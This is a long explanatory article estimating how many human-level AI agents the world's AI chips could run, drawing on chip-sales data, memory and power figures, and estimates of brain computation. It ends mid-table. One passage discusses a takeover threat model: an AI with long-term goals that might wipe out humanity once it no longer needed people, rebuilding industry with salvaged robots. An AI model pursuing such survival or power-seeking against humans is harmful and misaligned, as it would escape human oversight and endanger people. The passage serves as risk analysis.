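# Could existing AI chips run a large population of human-speed AI agents that keep learning?

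## What is being asked, and why does the answer matter?

Every running copy of an AI system takes up some share of the available chips. Forecasters use "AGI population" to mean the number of AI agents of roughly human ability that those chips could run at the same time. AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can do. An agent is one running copy with its own task, so a thousand copies of one program, each working on a different task, count as a thousand agents.

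The estimate is a division. Stewart Hunter and Taylor (2024), in *Counting AGIs*, divide the computing power available by the computing power it takes to run one AGI:

number of agents = usable computing capacity ÷ capacity that one agent needs

A data centre that can do 1,000 units of work a second can run 100 agents if each needs 10 units a second, but only 10 agents if each needs 100. Hardly anyone disputes this method, but published answers differ by a factor of more than a thousand because people disagree about the inputs, especially how much work each agent requires.

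### The vocabulary of the calculation

The capacity comes from AI chips, also called accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. These processors are built to do many of AI's calculations at the same time, while an ordinary processor works through calculations quickly but largely one after another.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as adding two prices on a receipt, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* measures every AI chip against the Nvidia H100, which has a specified speed of 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. A chip with twice that speed counts as two H100-equivalents. A person doing one sum a second would need about 63 million years to match one second of an H100 running at its specified speed. In real work, chips reach only part of that speed.

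A model's weights are the numbers it has learned, often many billions of them. Each weight is somewhat like a slider on a sound engineer's mixing desk, setting how strongly one part of the network acts on another. Training is the process of finding good values for the weights, and inference is running the model once they are set.

Language models read and write in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word, so a 300-word page is roughly 400 tokens. Stewart Hunter and Taylor use a standard rule of thumb for the arithmetic needed for inference, which is two FLOP per weight for each token. A model that uses 100 billion weights therefore needs 200 billion FLOP per token and 80 trillion for the page. An H100 running at its specified speed could do that much arithmetic in about a twenty-fifth of a second. In practice, a single page takes far longer because the chip also has to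 fetch the weights from memory repeatedly. The division therefore has to be done for memory as well as arithmetic, and whichever runs out first limits the number of agents.

The estimates concern the compute needed to run agents, and training them can take almost any multiple of that. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, compares the two in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023). Raising a newborn into a 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much brain activity as one year of that engineer's work. Extrapolations from language models put the ratio of training to running compute about ten million times higher. Byrnes offers no firm explanation for the gap.

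### Human-level, human-speed, and able to keep learning

A worker who could do everything a good employee can, at a normal pace, but forgot each day's work overnight would be human-level and human-speed but would never get better at the job. Discussions of "human-level AI" often don't distinguish between ability, speed and learning, but the number of agents that existing chips could run can vary greatly depending on which of these the agents must have.

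"Human-level" describes what an agent can do, and writers define it differently. Byrnes means an AI that could invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. Stewart Hunter and Taylor mean one that can do virtually anything a human professional can do, without supervision. In a 2025 issue of its newsletter, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, counted only work on tasks that AI systems could already perform and set no general standard. A population estimated under one definition does not apply under another. An agent that meets a lower standard also may not need less hardware. Byrnes suspects that an enormous language model might pass an easier test by brute force, while a more ingenious design would need far less hardware.

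Human-speed means finishing a piece of cognitive work in about the time a competent person would take. Byrnes treats this as a separate condition, and gives one probability for AI at full human speed on a given machine and another for AI at a fifth of that speed or better. Capacity that runs one very fast agent could often run several slower ones instead. An AI that writes quickly may still take as long as a person to finish a job. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that AI systems could produce a page in maybe 20 seconds. At that rate, a page that needs thirty drafts takes ten minutes, the same as for a person who writes one good draft in ten minutes.

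Continuous learning means gaining lasting knowledge and skill from experience while in use, as a person does on the job. Deployed language models mostly lack it. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence for a model as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After the freeze, the weights do not change, whatever users tell the model. Products that seem to remember their users keep notes in a separate database. *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), in the online publication Transformer, compares them to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on himself. Letting the weights change is not enough, because new lessons tend to overwrite old ones, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

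Byrnes thinks even very good notes would not be enough. In a discussion of his March 2026 post *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines a language model trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it. The model is then given linear algebra textbooks to read, with its weights frozen. Byrnes predicts that it could not build on the subject, because each sentence in the books connects one unfamiliar concept to another. For every token it writes, the model would have to make sense of all these concepts afresh, in a single pass through its layers. A human student would come to understand the same books because her brain would change over weeks of study.

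Someone in the same discussion replied that the model can write explanations for itself as it goes. Its stored record of the text so far would then serve much the same purpose as changed weights, and further training could teach it to write notes that it understands immediately. They concede that current models are bad at this. Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment, so the question remains open. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that researchers still largely treat continual learning as a matter of managing the text available to the model.

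The dispute matters for hardware because notes lengthen the text a model must consult, while changes to the weights require extra computation and perhaps a separate set of altered weights for each agent. It also matters whether agents learn separately or together. A commenter on *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (2026) suggested that a million copies could each gather a week of experience, which the developer would then use to train their successor. The copies would in effect share the computation needed for learning. Byrnes replied that a model trained on its own conclusions would lock in its mistakes and get worse over time. The commenter thought that checking the conclusions against experiments and human reviewers might prevent this.

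Nearly all the estimates assume that software with human-level ability already exists. They cover how much hardware it would need to run at human speed and, in some cases, to keep learning. AI Impacts' *Human-level hardware timeline* (2017) states that hardware matching the brain's operations per second at a similar cost yields human-level AI only if someone also has software at least as good as the brain's. Byrnes also assumes that engineers have had time to make the method efficient, as his figures are for about three years after it becomes widely known. A large estimate of how many agents could run is therefore not evidence that such agents will appear soon.

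### Two ways to estimate what one agent needs

One approach starts from the human brain, which works at human level and speed and learns continuously. Its operations per second and storage indicate what a machine running a similar algorithm would need. Byrnes treats the brain's computation as an upper bound on that requirement. Some people expect engineers to need far less computation than the brain uses, since evolution did not select for programming ability. Others expect machines to fall short of the brain for a long time, because programmers would have to reproduce its many finely tuned, evolved mechanisms. Byrnes mostly rejects the second view and agrees with the first only to a limited extent.

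The brain method suits an AI that works like a brain, which is the kind Byrnes expects. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he argues that the human cortex runs a fairly simple learning algorithm that nobody yet understands, and that language models will never do everything it does. In the 2026 interview he conceded that the power of recent language models would probably have surprised him, but he still thought some of their shortcomings were permanent. If he is wrong about that and the first human-level agents are language models, they could need much more compute than the brain figure, which would then show only that a more efficient design is possible.

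The other approach starts from language models as they are. It uses the measured or calculated computing resources needed per token to estimate how many tokens the available chips can produce, then divides by the number of tokens that correspond to a person's work. Epoch AI did this in 2025 for OpenAI's chips. The method needs no neuroscience and is based on machines that people can inspect. Its weak point is the conversion between tokens and human thought, since the two are not obviously equivalent. The computation needed for learning also has to be added separately, while a brain estimate already includes it because brains learn while they think.

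### Why people ask

In 2023, Byrnes gave four reasons why the answer matters. Governments have some hope of monitoring and regulating a human-level AI if it needs thousands of high-end chips in one place, but very little if it runs on a gaming PC. If running one takes an impossible amount of hardware and electricity, as some sceptics believe, AGI may never matter much. The other two reasons concern whether AI could survive without people and whether there is already a stock of idle computing capacity it could use.

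Byrnes also answers two objections. The first is that the absolute cost hardly matters, because whoever has the most chips will always have the smartest AI and can keep everyone else's in check. He doubts that large actors would use their advantage to protect the world from careless small ones. The second is that the first human-level AI will barely fit on the largest computers available, so the efficiency of later versions is a distraction. He replies that a small team might make the discovery on modest hardware, and that people would still have to deal with the later, cheaper versions when they arrived.

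The idle capacity is called "compute overhang" or "hardware overhang". AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) defines it as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. Many more systems would then probably be running almost immediately after the first. If the software arrives while the hardware is still expensive, powerful AI stays rare for a while.

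Not everyone uses the term this way. The forum post *Taboo compute overhang* says the term has no agreed definition, and prefers to use it for cases where developers could quickly scale up their largest training runs. It objects to the AI Impacts sense because very little hardware would be needed with good enough methods, so the claim that enough hardware exists is uninformative unless one specifies the method. The objection is fair, so a population estimate has to state what one agent needs. One commenter defended the broader idea, arguing that it is still worth asking how likely it is that a few easily found insights would make AGI much cheaper to build.

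Some people base policy arguments on the overhang. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that reaching AGI sooner would probably mean a slower and more manageable transition, because fewer spare chips would be available. Byrnes answers that if one agent needs as little computing power as he thinks, the overhang already exists and hurrying cannot prevent it. The companion site to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also objects, in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?* (2025), that intelligence probably has thresholds, so abilities could jump even if developers had kept most of the world's chips busy.

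The question interests economists because it bears on the supply of labour. According to Epoch AI, a shortage of workers holds back economic growth, and no country can double its population every year. Computing can expand faster than that. OpenAI's spending on it rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If AI could fully replace human workers, the workforce could grow as fast as the stock of chips. Epoch AI splits the problem into how many "digital workers" companies could deploy now, how far AI is from full substitution, and how quickly both are changing. Its 2025 calculation covers only the number deployable and leaves out how fast the systems run. Epoch AI also warns that AI systems of the time could not do everything that the people in the comparison do.

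A population of agents far smaller than the human workforce could still matter if it worked on AI itself. Stewart Hunter and Taylor estimate that thousands to tens of thousands of people are behind recent AI progress, and expect a similar number of human-level agents to speed it up substantially. They also consider what happens if progress stops at about human level, for instance because governments impose a pause or a war over Taiwan cuts off the supply of chips. The effect of AGI on society would then depend heavily on how many agents the chips already built could run.

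According to an old argument about AI risk, an AI with long-term goals would have no motive to wipe out humanity while it needed people to keep the power grid and chip factories running. This raises the question of whether AI could survive without people. Byrnes imagines that, after a catastrophe, a single AI with a solar cell and one remotely operated robot builds a second robot from salvaged car parts, then a third and a fourth. This scenario works if each robot's controller needs about one chip, but not if it needs a data centre with 10,000 high-end GPUs, though one AI might well steer several robots and leave routine movements to simpler software. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he adds that a large stock of existing chips makes such a recovery much more plausible, but says his wider pessimism does not depend on it.

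Which chips to count depends on which of these worries prompts the question. Stewart Hunter and Taylor count roughly what one developer used for training. They argue that rivals would keep their own chips and that a government project might refuse to use outside machines for security reasons. This is reasonable for the first months after a breakthrough, but it looks weaker later, because a company whose agents could do almost any remote job could afford to outbid most other customers for rented chips as existing contracts ran out. An AI trying to keep industry running after a catastrophe could use any chip that still worked and had power. The choice makes a real difference to the answer because much of the world's AI computing capacity is in use outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026).

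## How many AI chips exist, and who uses them?

By the end of 2025, companies had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million Nvidia H100s, and roughly 16 million H100-equivalents (H100e) of that was probably running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The worked examples that follow use the 16 million figure, which is an estimate because chip companies do not consistently publish how many chips they sell. Researchers infer the number from what the companies do publish, which is mostly revenue.

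### From revenue to chips

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is a public database of the AI chips that the largest designers have sold or shipped since 2022. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia accounts for over 13 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e).

Nvidia reports its data-centre chip revenue every quarter. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI splits that revenue among the chip models on sale, based on what Nvidia's executives tell investors. It then divides each model's revenue by its average price, estimated from press reports and analysts, to estimate how many were sold.

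The estimated number of chips depends heavily on the assumed price. Epoch AI attributes about $126 billion of revenue to Nvidia's Hopper generation, which consists mainly of the H100 and its successor, the H200. That is about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips outside China. Epoch AI's model now gives 4.3 million, but this close match is weak evidence that the method works, because Epoch AI raised its price assumptions partly in response to Huang's statement.

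Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, is a better test of the model. The model estimates 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million implied by Huang's statement. Epoch AI suggests that the model may assign too much revenue to Hopper or underestimate sales of the cheaper Blackwell versions, but it has not determined the cause. A 15% error is small compared with the disagreements about how much hardware one agent needs.

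The other designers publish less. Google buys its TPUs through the chip company Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates their number from Broadcom's revenue and an estimate of each chip's manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's profit. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, it relies mainly on a figure Amazon disclosed, and for Huawei's chips, on outside analysts.

These estimates can change a lot. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Trainium2 from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million in March 2026, after it got Amazon's own number. A Trainium2 does about two thirds as much arithmetic as an H100, so the correction removed about 0.7 million H100e, or less than 4% of the world total. In January 2026, Epoch had raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's TPUs by 36%, mostly because it concluded that Google had switched to faster models earlier than it had thought. Its estimate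 of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%.

Epoch AI gives 90% intervals for many of its figures, and most run from about two thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it. The intervals are narrower for Nvidia's best-documented chips. For the third quarter of 2025, it estimated sales of the B300, a Blackwell chip, at 541,000 (461,000 to 638,000). Its estimate for Google's TPUv7, which was just entering production, was 51,000 (24,000 to 78,000). Independent errors partly cancel when the chips are added together, but the total would still be wrong if a mistake affected many prices in the same direction.

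### What an H100-equivalent measures

Google's TPUv7 can do about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. An older chip counts as less than one H100e. The table gives Epoch AI's conversions for several chips and the maximum power each can draw continuously. The last column gives the ratio of the two.

| Chip | Designer | H100e per chip | Maximum power (watts) | Watts per H100e |
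|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 0.3 | 400 | about 1,270 |
| H100 | Nvidia | 1.0 | 700 | 700 |
| Trainium2 | Amazon | 0.7 | 500 | about 750 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 1,200 | about 475 |
| B300 | Nvidia | 2.5 | 1,400 | about 550 |
| TPUv7 | Google | 2.3 | 960 | about 410 |

H100e compares chips only by their rated speed at 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that chips also differ in how much memory they have, how fast they can read it and how stable their software is. An H200 counts the same as an H100, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. A B300 counts the same as a B200, although it has about 50% more memory and is about 50% faster on 4-bit numbers, which some developers now use to run models.

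Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, where arithmetic is usually the limit. It is less reliable for running agents, because a chip generating text often has to wait for data from memory. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an index of inference performance that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that capacity for agentic inference, measured this way, grew 4.6-fold in a year while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so the average H100e became about three quarters more useful for running agents. A population estimate that treats every H100e as equal will therefore be too low for newer chips if it was right for older ones.

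A million H100e also count the same whether the chips are in one building or spread across a thousand. Location would matter a lot to a company training a single enormous model, because the chips would have to exchange data constantly. It matters much less for a population of agents, because each agent needs fast connections only among the chips that run its model.

### The size of the stock, and how fast it grows

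Epoch AI published its first world total on January 8, 2026 (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*). The total was more than 15 million H100e (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*). By May the figure was about 20 million, but it covered all of 2025, while the January data included Nvidia's sales only up to late October. The stock therefore did not grow by a third between January and May.

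Sales in the missing months were large. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, puts Nvidia's shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at 2.96 million H100e, or 65.5% of the total for the companies shown. Google shipped 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000. Together, the five companies shipped about 4.5 million H100e in three months, more than a fifth of everything sold since 2022.

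A chip that has left the factory may not be running yet. If installation takes one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, which is about 16 million H100e. If it takes two quarters, the figure falls to 12 million. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it was giving times in weeks. But Nvidia may record a sale when a server manufacturer takes the chips, some time before they reach a data centre, which would make the delay between sale and use longer. One quarter is a reasonable middle estimate, though 12 million is quite possible.

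The reference stock in operations per second is then:

16 million × 1.979 × 10^15 FLOP/s ≈ 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP/s

That is 32 billion trillion operations a second at peak. Divided equally among everyone alive, it would be one H100e for about every 500 people, or about 4 trillion operations a second per person.

The growth rate depends on the period. Epoch AI fitted a trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards and found growth of about 3.3-fold a year (90% interval 2.7 to 4.1), doubling roughly every seven months. That period includes 2023, when ChatGPT had just set off a rush for chips and quarterly sales were growing about sixfold a year. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that quarterly sales had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a pause between Nvidia's chip generations.

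Any total for autumn 2026 based on these rates is an extrapolation. If the stock of 20 million grew 3.3-fold a year for nine months, companies would have sold about 49 million H100e by the end of September 2026. On the more recent trend, sales would have risen from 4.5 million in the last quarter of 2025 to about 5.7 million, 7.1 million and 9 million in the next three quarters, bringing the total to about 42 million.

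The lower figure looks more likely. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, roughly twice Google's figure for the last quarter of 2025. That pace would be about 2.6-fold growth a year, close to the industry's recent trend. If a total of 42 million H100e had been sold, about 33 million would be running at the end of September 2026, assuming the same one-quarter delay for installation. That is twice the reference stock, so all else being equal, existing chips could run twice as many agents.

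### How much memory the chips have

A running model's weights have to sit in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), fast memory attached directly to the AI chip. If every agent needs its own altered copy of the weights to learn, the total amount of HBM could limit the number of agents before the chips' computing speed does.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for the largest and newest part of the stock. Nvidia sells most of its Blackwell chips in racks, each a cabinet of 72 chips wired closely together. By the end of 2025 it had sold about 27,000 racks of the GB200 type, with 13.4 terabytes of HBM each, and about 21,000 of the GB300 type, with 20.7 terabytes. A terabyte is a trillion bytes. The total is:

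27,000 × 13.4 TB + 21,000 × 20.7 TB ≈ 800,000 TB

Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, takes up half a terabyte when each weight is stored in half a byte. These racks could therefore hold 1.6 million copies of the model, with no room left for the text each copy was working on. If the agents all shared one set of weights, the same memory could serve many more of them.

The calculation assumes that all the GB200 and GB300 chips are in racks of 72, and it includes chips that had been sold but were not yet running. The racks have roughly 40% of the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide. If the remaining chips have about as much memory for their speed, a rough extrapolation from the Blackwell figure gives about 2 million terabytes for everything sold by the end of 2025, and about 1.6 million for the reference stock. The H100 has slightly less memory per H100e than the Blackwell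 average and the H200 has considerably more, so the assumption is at least plausible for Nvidia's older chips.

### Who uses the chips

Most of the world's AI chips belong to a few large companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's capacity. Epoch AI's customs data suggest that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

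The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones using them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use, and Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much hardware five leading American laboratories were using for research, training and inference in December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100e in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
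|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The figure for OpenAI is based on unusually direct evidence. The company disclosed that its computing capacity drew about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI's new chips each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, and calculated how many of them would draw that much power. The result agrees well with Epoch AI's separate estimate of 1.64 million H100e, which it based on OpenAI's reported spending on rented computing.

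Anthropic's figure is less certain because it relies largely on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are hard to estimate because outsiders don't know exactly how the parent companies divide their chips. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers but also runs some of DeepMind's models for them. The rest is split between DeepMind and products that have little to do with frontier AI.

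The five central estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the reference stock. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the leading laboratories probably used less than half of the world's capacity. But that conclusion depends on how long chips take to install. If only 12 million H100e were running, the five laboratories would have been using about half.

Epoch AI does not fully break down the remainder. Some of it runs open models that anyone can download, and some belongs to smaller AI developers. Much of it probably runs systems other than chatbots. The systems that choose what appears in an Instagram feed are also large neural networks, and outside analysts thought in mid-2025 that Meta split its chips about equally between such recommendation systems and frontier AI. Other chips generate images and video, or are used in biology and robotics.

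Even the leading AI laboratories use only part of their computing capacity to serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI split its capacity about evenly between inference and research, which includes training new models. A laboratory that suddenly had human-level agents could run them on its research chips, but this would delay its next model. Chips now used to select advertisements would be harder for it to obtain, which is one reason people disagree about which chips to count.

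Capacity can move between companies quickly, though. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100e that xAI had built for itself, along with part of its successor. It will pay up to $15 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic have also been expanding faster than the industry. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives a simple illustration in which the two companies start with 20% of the world's capacity and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. They could not outgrow the industry for much longer after that, because they would already hold most of its capacity.

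### Electricity

Epoch AI calculates the power demand of chips from the maximum that each chip model can draw continuously. For the 15 million H100e in its January 2026 release, the total was over 10 gigawatts, about twice the average consumption of New York City. This figure excludes the rest of the server, the networks and the cooling, which roughly double the total for a data centre.

On those figures, each H100e needs about 1.3 kilowatts, and the reference stock needs about 21 gigawatts. OpenAI disclosed a similar ratio of 1.9 gigawatts for 1.74 million H100e, or 1.1 kilowatts each, which probably covers the computing equipment but not the cooling. An average American home also uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so the reference stock draws about as much power as 17 million homes.

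Sceptics worry that electricity would make human-level agents impractical, but whether it does depends almost entirely on how many chips each agent needs. An agent that needed a single H100e would use as much electricity as one household, which would cost about 13 cents an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. Renting the hardware costs far more. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid around $1.95 an hour per H100e in 2024. An agent that needed 10,000 H100e would use as much power as a town, and its electricity alone would cost about $1,300 an hour.

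The 16 million H100e are already running, so they already have a power supply. Switching them from advertisements or chatbots to human-level agents would require few new power stations, though chips that now sit idle for part of the day would use more electricity if agents kept them busy. Newer chips need less electricity for the same computation. A TPUv7 uses about a third as much power per H100e as an A100, which first shipped in 2020.

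### Chips that wear out, and chips outside the count

Epoch AI does not subtract chips that have broken down or that their owners have stopped using. It estimates that an Nvidia AI chip typically lasts three to six years. The omission hardly affects the total, because the stock has grown so fast that most of it is new. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to only about 0.3 million H100e sold by Nvidia and Google in 2022 and 1.3 million in 2023. If all of those chips had been scrapped by the end of 2025, the total of 20 million would fall by about 8%.

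Wear would matter far more if chip production stopped, as in Stewart Hunter and Taylor's scenario of a war over Taiwan. About two thirds of the stock at the end of 2025 was less than a year old. If chips last three to six years, most of that stock would last until somewhere between 2028 and 2031. The number of agents it could run would then fall unless people learned to run them on less hardware.

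The count also excludes the AI chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves, although both companies make far fewer than Google or Amazon. It excludes Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and its gaming cards too. The gaming cards are the most important omission if Byrnes is right that a human-level AI might run on a gaming PC.

Nvidia's accounts give a loose upper limit on how many gaming cards it sells. Its data-centre division has brought in more than 80% of its revenue since 2024. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, the division's revenue was $115 billion, so gaming cards and everything else Nvidia sold brought in at most about $29 billion. At an average of $500 per card, Nvidia sold at most 58 million cards that year. If each had a twentieth of the speed of an H100, they would add up to about 2.9 million H100e. The price and speed are illustrative guesses, and the true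 figure must be lower because the $29 billion includes other products. Still, several years of sales could be a noticeable fraction of the reference stock.

Much of that capacity would be hard to use for agents like today's language models. A gaming card typically has between 8 and 32 gigabytes of memory, so even with 32-gigabyte cards, holding the weights of Kimi K2.6 would take 16 of them. Cards in different homes would have to exchange data over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the wiring inside a rack. An agent small enough to fit on a single card would avoid both problems. Many more machines could then run an agent than any count of data-centre chips suggests, and most would be in private homes.

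## How many operations per second would match a human brain?

With the right software, a computer could probably match a human brain at about 10^15 operations per second, roughly half the specified speed of one Nvidia H100. Carlsmith (2020) reached this estimate after consulting more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

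Carlsmith's estimate is tentative. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to match a human brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21, a million times as much, is necessary. Neuroscientists have no consensus on the answer. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, suspects that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low figures.

He compares the exercise to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. If the old bridge has 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 bricks are enough for a bridge, though a better design might use fewer.

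### Four methods

Carlsmith considers four ways of making the estimate, and relies mostly on counting the signals that pass between brain cells.

| Method | What it uses | Result in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals at synapses, the connections between brain cells | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Functional | Brain tissue whose work a computer can already do | 10^12 to 10^15 from older retina estimates, 10^16 to 10^20 from newer retina models |
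| Limit | The brain's energy supply | At most about 10^22 |
| Communication | How often signals cross the brain's connections | 10^16 to a few times 10^17 |

Some functional estimates start from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue in the eye. The robotics researcher Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a computer could do the retina's work with 10^9 calculations a second, and scaled this up to 10^14 for the whole brain. Deep neural networks that predict exactly when retinal cells fire need far more computation, so the newer range is much higher.

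Other starting points give results closer to Moravec's. The inventor Ray Kurzweil scaled up a simulation of 10,000 cells in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain. The simulation needed about 10^8 calculations a second, or 10,000 per cell, so 100 billion cells would need 10^15. Eric Drexler compared AI systems for narrow tasks with the parts of the brain that do similar work. According to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, his comparisons suggest that the brain's basic capacity is below 10^15. Carlsmith gives all these estimates less weight than the signal count, because the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain and nobody fully knows what the visual cortex does.

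The energy method gives an upper limit on the brain's operations per second. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. Anders Sandberg divided the brain's power by this minimum in 2016 and got about 1.6 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. He took the minimum as 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, but the standard formula gives nearly 3 × 10^-21 at body temperature, so the limit should be about 7 × 10^21. Laughlin and colleagues estimated in 1998 that synapses and cells use between 10^5 and 10^8 times the minimum energy. If that holds across the brain, the limit drops to roughly 10^14 to 10^17, about the same range as the signal count gives.

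AI Impacts devised the communication estimate. It estimated that signals cross connections in the brain between 0.18 × 10^14 and 6.4 × 10^14 times per second. It then looked at a few computers and found that they managed about 1.7 billion comparable crossings for every trillion FLOP. At that ratio, a machine that matched the brain's traffic would do at least 10^16 FLOP/s. The method assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic, which seems doubtful, and Carlsmith did not vet it.

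### Counting the signals

A neuron, or nerve cell, sends a brief electrical pulse called a spike along a fibre that branches to many other neurons. At each synapse the spike pushes the receiving neuron a little towards firing or away from it. How hard it pushes depends on the strength of that synapse, and learning changes the strengths. Carlsmith reasons that whatever happens inside a cell affects a person's performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends. A program that reproduced the signals could leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry. The estimate is then:

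FLOP/s = synapses × signals per synapse per second × FLOP per signal

The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, and most estimates give each one between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses on average. That makes 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

Many older estimates assumed that neurons fire 10 or even 100 times a second. Carlsmith uses 0.1 to 1, mainly because energy limits how often neurons can fire. Lennie calculated in 2003 that the cortex, the brain's outer layer, has enough energy for each neuron to fire about 0.16 times a second on average. At 1.8 times a second, the neurons would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 they would use more than the whole body. Electrodes also tend to pick up the most active cells, so averages from recordings are probably too high.

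For each signal, the simplest model adds the strength of the synapse to a running total in the receiving neuron, which takes one FLOP. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP per signal, high enough to cover an estimate by Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP for the way a signal's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough, since a synapse seems to store only a few bits. An H100-equivalent is also defined at 8-bit precision.

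The table starts with the lowest value of every factor and raises them one at a time.

| Synapses | Signals per second at each | FLOP per signal | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^13 |
| 10^15 | 0.1 | 1 | 10^14 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 1 | 10^15 |
| 10^15 | 1 | 100 | 10^17 |

Estimates of the number of synapses and the firing rate each span a factor of ten, and estimates of the operations needed per signal span a factor of a hundred. Taking a value near the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale gives 3 × 10^14 synapses × 0.3 signals per second × 10 operations per signal, or about 10^15 operations per second. If neurons fired ten times a second, the top of the range would rise to 10^18.

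This method counts no operations for a synapse while no signal is arriving, but some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step. In the discussion of *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, a computer engineer multiplied 68 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 1,000 updates per second, and got 6.8 × 10^16 operations per second, or about 34 H100-equivalents. The same connections firing once a second would need a thousandth as many operations. Carlsmith regards the difference as an engineering problem because most of the extra updates do no useful work, though today's chips are poor at skipping them.

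His range of 10^13 to 10^17 is meant to cover learning as well as signalling, which matters because a human-level agent would have to keep learning. He finds it plausible, though far from certain, that other processes, such as chemicals spreading between cells, would add comparatively little.

### How much does a single neuron compute?

The count above also leaves out the computation needed to determine when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a simulation may have to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while a synapse receives a signal perhaps once every one to ten seconds. The number of neuron checks per second would then be roughly the same as the number of synaptic signals, and the amount of extra computation would depend on how complicated the rule for firing is.

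Carlsmith works out the cost of several rules for 100 billion neurons. The last column converts the totals into H100-equivalents at full specified speed.

| Model of when a neuron fires | FLOP per neuron | Whole brain, FLOP/s | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold, as in many artificial networks | 1 per 10 milliseconds | 10^13 | 0.005 |
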